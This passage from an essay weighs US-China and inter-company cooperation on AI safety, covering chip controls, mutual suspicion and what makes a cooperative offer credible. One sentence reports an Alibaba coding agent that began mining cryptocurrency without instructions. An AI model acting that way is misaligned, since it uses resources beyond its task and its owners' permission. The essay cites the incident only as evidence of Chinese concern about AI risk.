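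Anthropic's work for the American government is another reason. The Fudan researchers cite a *Financial Times* report that the company sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presumes that the targets were China and Iran. If so, Anthropic was asking China to cooperate on safety while helping to attack Chinese networks.

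The researchers also argue that Anthropic's two limits on military use mainly protect Americans. One forbids mass surveillance of Americans but not of anyone else. The criticism is less fair to the other limit, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because foreigners would be the most likely victims of such weapons.

Beijing also worries about who decides what counts as a danger. In late August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, set terms for the coming talks. It said the United States must first prove that its own companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also called for the two countries to jointly distinguish "genuine security threats" from ordinary competition, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials had seen Washington justify export controls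 on national security grounds, and feared it would use AI safety the same way.

Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks Chinese observers often misread Americans such as Amodei. Analysts in Beijing search balance sheets and polls for a hidden motive and miss how firmly Amodei believes that democracies must lead in AI. When Zhang explained this to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years, the man was baffled that the explanation could be so simple. But Amodei's sincerity might not reassure Beijing, because he wants China to stay behind.

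Chinese opinion is not uniformly hostile. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes Chinese coverage sympathetic to Western safety arguments. One article called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though the essay it discussed described the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat.

### The American reply

Anthropic argues that a larger American lead would make cooperation easier. It wrote in May that such a lead would help its efforts to engage with Chinese experts on AI safety. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, makes a fuller argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

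McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in the spring of 2026, close enough to believe it could catch up and therefore unwilling to accept limits. He would tighten chip controls until the gap was 18 or 24 months. A Chinese government that feared American AI and saw itself falling further behind might then welcome an agreement that restrained the United States even modestly. McGuire thinks China would also comply, because it would expect the United States to detect cheating with its superior models.

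This answers the charge of contradiction, since someone can sincerely want a slowdown and believe that pressure is the way to get one. But a United States with a two-year lead would have less reason to limit itself, and McGuire doesn't explain why it would do so. He also writes that an agreement today would be "impossible to verify", so his plan depends on future AI being much better at detecting violations.

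Pressure may also make China race harder. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country takes a step to defend itself, others see it as aggression and respond, and each side becomes less safe. The Asia Society paper similarly argues that denying chips to China will speed up the development of Chinese alternatives.

### American grounds for suspicion

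American sceptics often point to the Geneva talks of 2024, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire concludes that the Chinese government treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that China has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI at all.

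McGuire also doubts that China would keep an agreement. He says its record on arms control is poor and that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of them blame Soviet concessions for the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which frightened Washington and Moscow into signing their first agreements within nine months.

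Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, testified to the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of the most important technologies rather than coexistence. If he is right, China cares even more about relative gains than the United States does, and a deal that brought it close to parity would only encourage it to keep pursuing dominance. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Chhabra is not a neutral witness.

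American officials are also wary of unofficial talks between academics and retired officials from the two countries, alleging that China sends spies to them. *The Economist* gives no details of the allegation, so outsiders cannot judge how common this is. Seth Center, who led the American team in Geneva, calls China's approach to official talks "scripted" and unsuitable for a subject that changes so fast. Several Chinese agencies also share responsibility for AI, which makes it hard to know who can agree to anything.

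Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives much the same account of Geneva as McGuire and also rejects trading chips for safety promises, but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks China has since begun to take extreme risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Singer would therefore hold talks about testing now instead of waiting for a larger American lead.

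### China's reply

In April, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called American accusations of intellectual property theft from AI laboratories "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). On distillation, the ministry of commerce denied the charge but also called the practice common in both countries, which weakened its case.

An adviser to the Chinese government told *The Economist* that Beijing might no longer need to link chips to talks on AI, because Chinese laboratories had released so many impressive models since April. Dropping the link would remove one of the main American objections. However, Xi asked for looser chip controls on his visit to Washington the same month, so the link had not disappeared.

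China can also point to its own worries about AI. In 2025 Alibaba revealed that one of its coding agents had begun mining cryptocurrency without instructions. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not continuously improve themselves without people involved. According to the research group Concordia AI, China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026 (cited in Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). But publishing research is easier than exercising restraint, and only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

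*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives the most balanced Chinese account. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, criticises Washington for seeking talks while expanding sanctions, but also admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda. She worries that researchers who join unofficial talks in good faith may later have trouble travelling. She suggests meeting online or in other countries, which would protect the researchers but do little to prevent spying.

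The risk of spying is also a poor reason to avoid talks altogether. Chow reported that former American officials expect Washington to learn about China's weaknesses from official talks. Both sides therefore go partly to gather information, and a government that knows this can decide beforehand what its experts may discuss.

### Why eagerness is weak evidence

A country that is behind in AI would benefit from sharing whether or not it is sincere, so its offer alone doesn't reveal its motives. When two countries pool what they know, the one that knows less usually learns more. China's offers of open models and AI for poorer countries also win it users and influence. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di openly recommends using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

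A rival may doubt a leader's proposal to freeze AI progress because a freeze would protect the leader's position. A leader might propose one because it fears AI or only because it wants to stay ahead. A rival may also distrust an offer because the leader seems eager to make it. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026).

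An action is strong evidence of good faith only if an insincere government would be unlikely to take it. Suppose a leader thinks a rival is 30% likely to be sincere, and that only a sincere rival would keep a deal. Suppose also that a sincere rival would be 90% likely to offer to share, and an insincere one 80% likely. After receiving the offer, the leader should raise the estimate only to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 33%.

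Now suppose the rival makes a sacrifice that a sincere government would make with a probability of 0.6 and an insincere one with a probability of 0.1. The estimate rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. In the earlier example of a deal that set the leader back four months, the leader needed *q* to be above 60%, so the sacrifice would change its answer but the offer to share would not. These numbers are also invented, but the example shows why sincere governments can make many friendly offers without persuading each other.

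The most convincing offers would therefore go against the interests of the side making them. For example, a leader could slow down before the follower did, or a follower could accept limits while still catching up.

### What would make an offer credible?

A government can start by applying at home the rules it wants its rival to accept. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagines Xi answering an American request for a slowdown by telling Trump to do something about his own AI first. Yuyuantantian's demand for equal rules is much the same. The United States could make the audits its companies accepted in September legally binding, and China could require its other leading developers to publish safety results. These steps would require some sacrifice, and the other government could check them largely by reading public documents.

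Admitting a weakness also suggests sincerity, because it is embarrassing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* mentions a Chinese technical committee that published a realistic assessment of the vulnerabilities in Chinese models. A government that only wanted to look responsible would have had more reason to publish another statement of principles instead.

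For the same reason, the incident channel announced in September could become good evidence of each government's intentions. It is reciprocal, and both governments can use it without revealing how anyone trains a model. Neither learned much about the other from the agreement itself, because they had to give up almost nothing to set up the channel. They will learn more when one of them has an accident that it could have hidden. If it sends a prompt warning, the other can compare the details with its own network records. Xiao would begin with an even smaller step, naming emergency contacts at the relevant agencies.

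Some promises are easy to believe because a government gives up nothing by keeping them. Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons is an example, and McGuire thinks this may be the only military use of AI on which the two countries could agree so easily. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) explains why other promises would be harder. Models that find unknown software flaws or persuade people to become informants are dangerous when an enemy has them, but both governments want them. Keeping an easy promise is therefore weak evidence that a government would keep a promise to give up something it wants.

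Restraint in the wider dispute would help too. In September, Xiao asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. Five days later, the United States tightened its chip controls again. Washington may have had good reasons, but waiting a few weeks would have been an easy way to show that it took the talks seriously. China, in turn, could stop asking for chips in discussions about AI safety. American sceptics would find that hard to dismiss because China badly wants the chips.

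Thorbecke argues that each country needs to see enough of what the other fears and how it is responding, but that they don't need to trust each other. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that without that visibility, leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst". Wagman similarly wants shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce.

When exchanges become more technical, each side will have to withhold some information. Singer would let American and Chinese experts discuss how to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave, but not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or share specialist knowledge of biology that could increase the danger. Developers would advise the American government on what to protect. If these exchanges went well, the governments could move on to steps that revealed more, and by then each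 would have some evidence of how the other behaves.

### When the rivals are companies

When both rivals are American companies, investors, staff and customers matter more than national security. A month's lead is worth the sales and investment it attracts. A company would still gain from lower shared risk, because one bad accident could bring lawsuits and strict regulation for the whole industry.

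Engineers move easily between American laboratories, so more of what a company shared would have reached its rivals anyway. If *p* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, a deal that set a company back four months would require *q* to be above only 0.24. Companies can also sign confidentiality agreements that a court will enforce, but no court can make China obey a treaty. However, antitrust law restricts what competitors can promise each other about slowing down.

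Investors can push a company to refuse an offer or to accept it. Someone who owns shares only in Anthropic wants it to beat OpenAI, while someone who owns shares in several AI companies has less reason to care which of them leads and more reason to fear an accident that would hurt them all. Thorbecke urges investors in both countries to press for safety because a sudden loss of confidence in AI would devastate the markets.

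Rival executives distrust each other's motives, much as governments do. According to the Fudan researchers, Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market to protect its position or to slow its competitors to give itself room to develop. But Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so such suspicion need not be permanent.

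A company's staff can make a deal harder to accept. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read post in September that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He had stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. He also felt he had to join the "cruel arms race", since other companies would build the same models if he stopped. Zhang found that readers in China's technology community overwhelmingly supported him. If DeepSeek's managers signed an agreement with Anthropic, they might have to defend it to employees who had joined partly to stop Anthropic from winning.

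In the United States, staff have pushed the other way, and more than 1,200 of them signed the July statement on pacing AI. Staff could also make a company's promise more believable, because they would know if the company was cheating and could resign or speak out.

It is easier for companies than for governments to find an outsider both sides trust. When Anthropic gave METR's evaluators permanent access, competitors learned almost none of its secrets, but they gained some reason to believe its account of its own risks. In the model, this raises *q* while keeping *s* low. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic could not remove confidential findings from METR's public reports.

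Holding back a finished model would be even more convincing, because competitors could see the delay and it would cost the company money. But many customers can switch to another model in an afternoon, so a company is unlikely to go first unless the delay is short or it expects its rivals to do the same.
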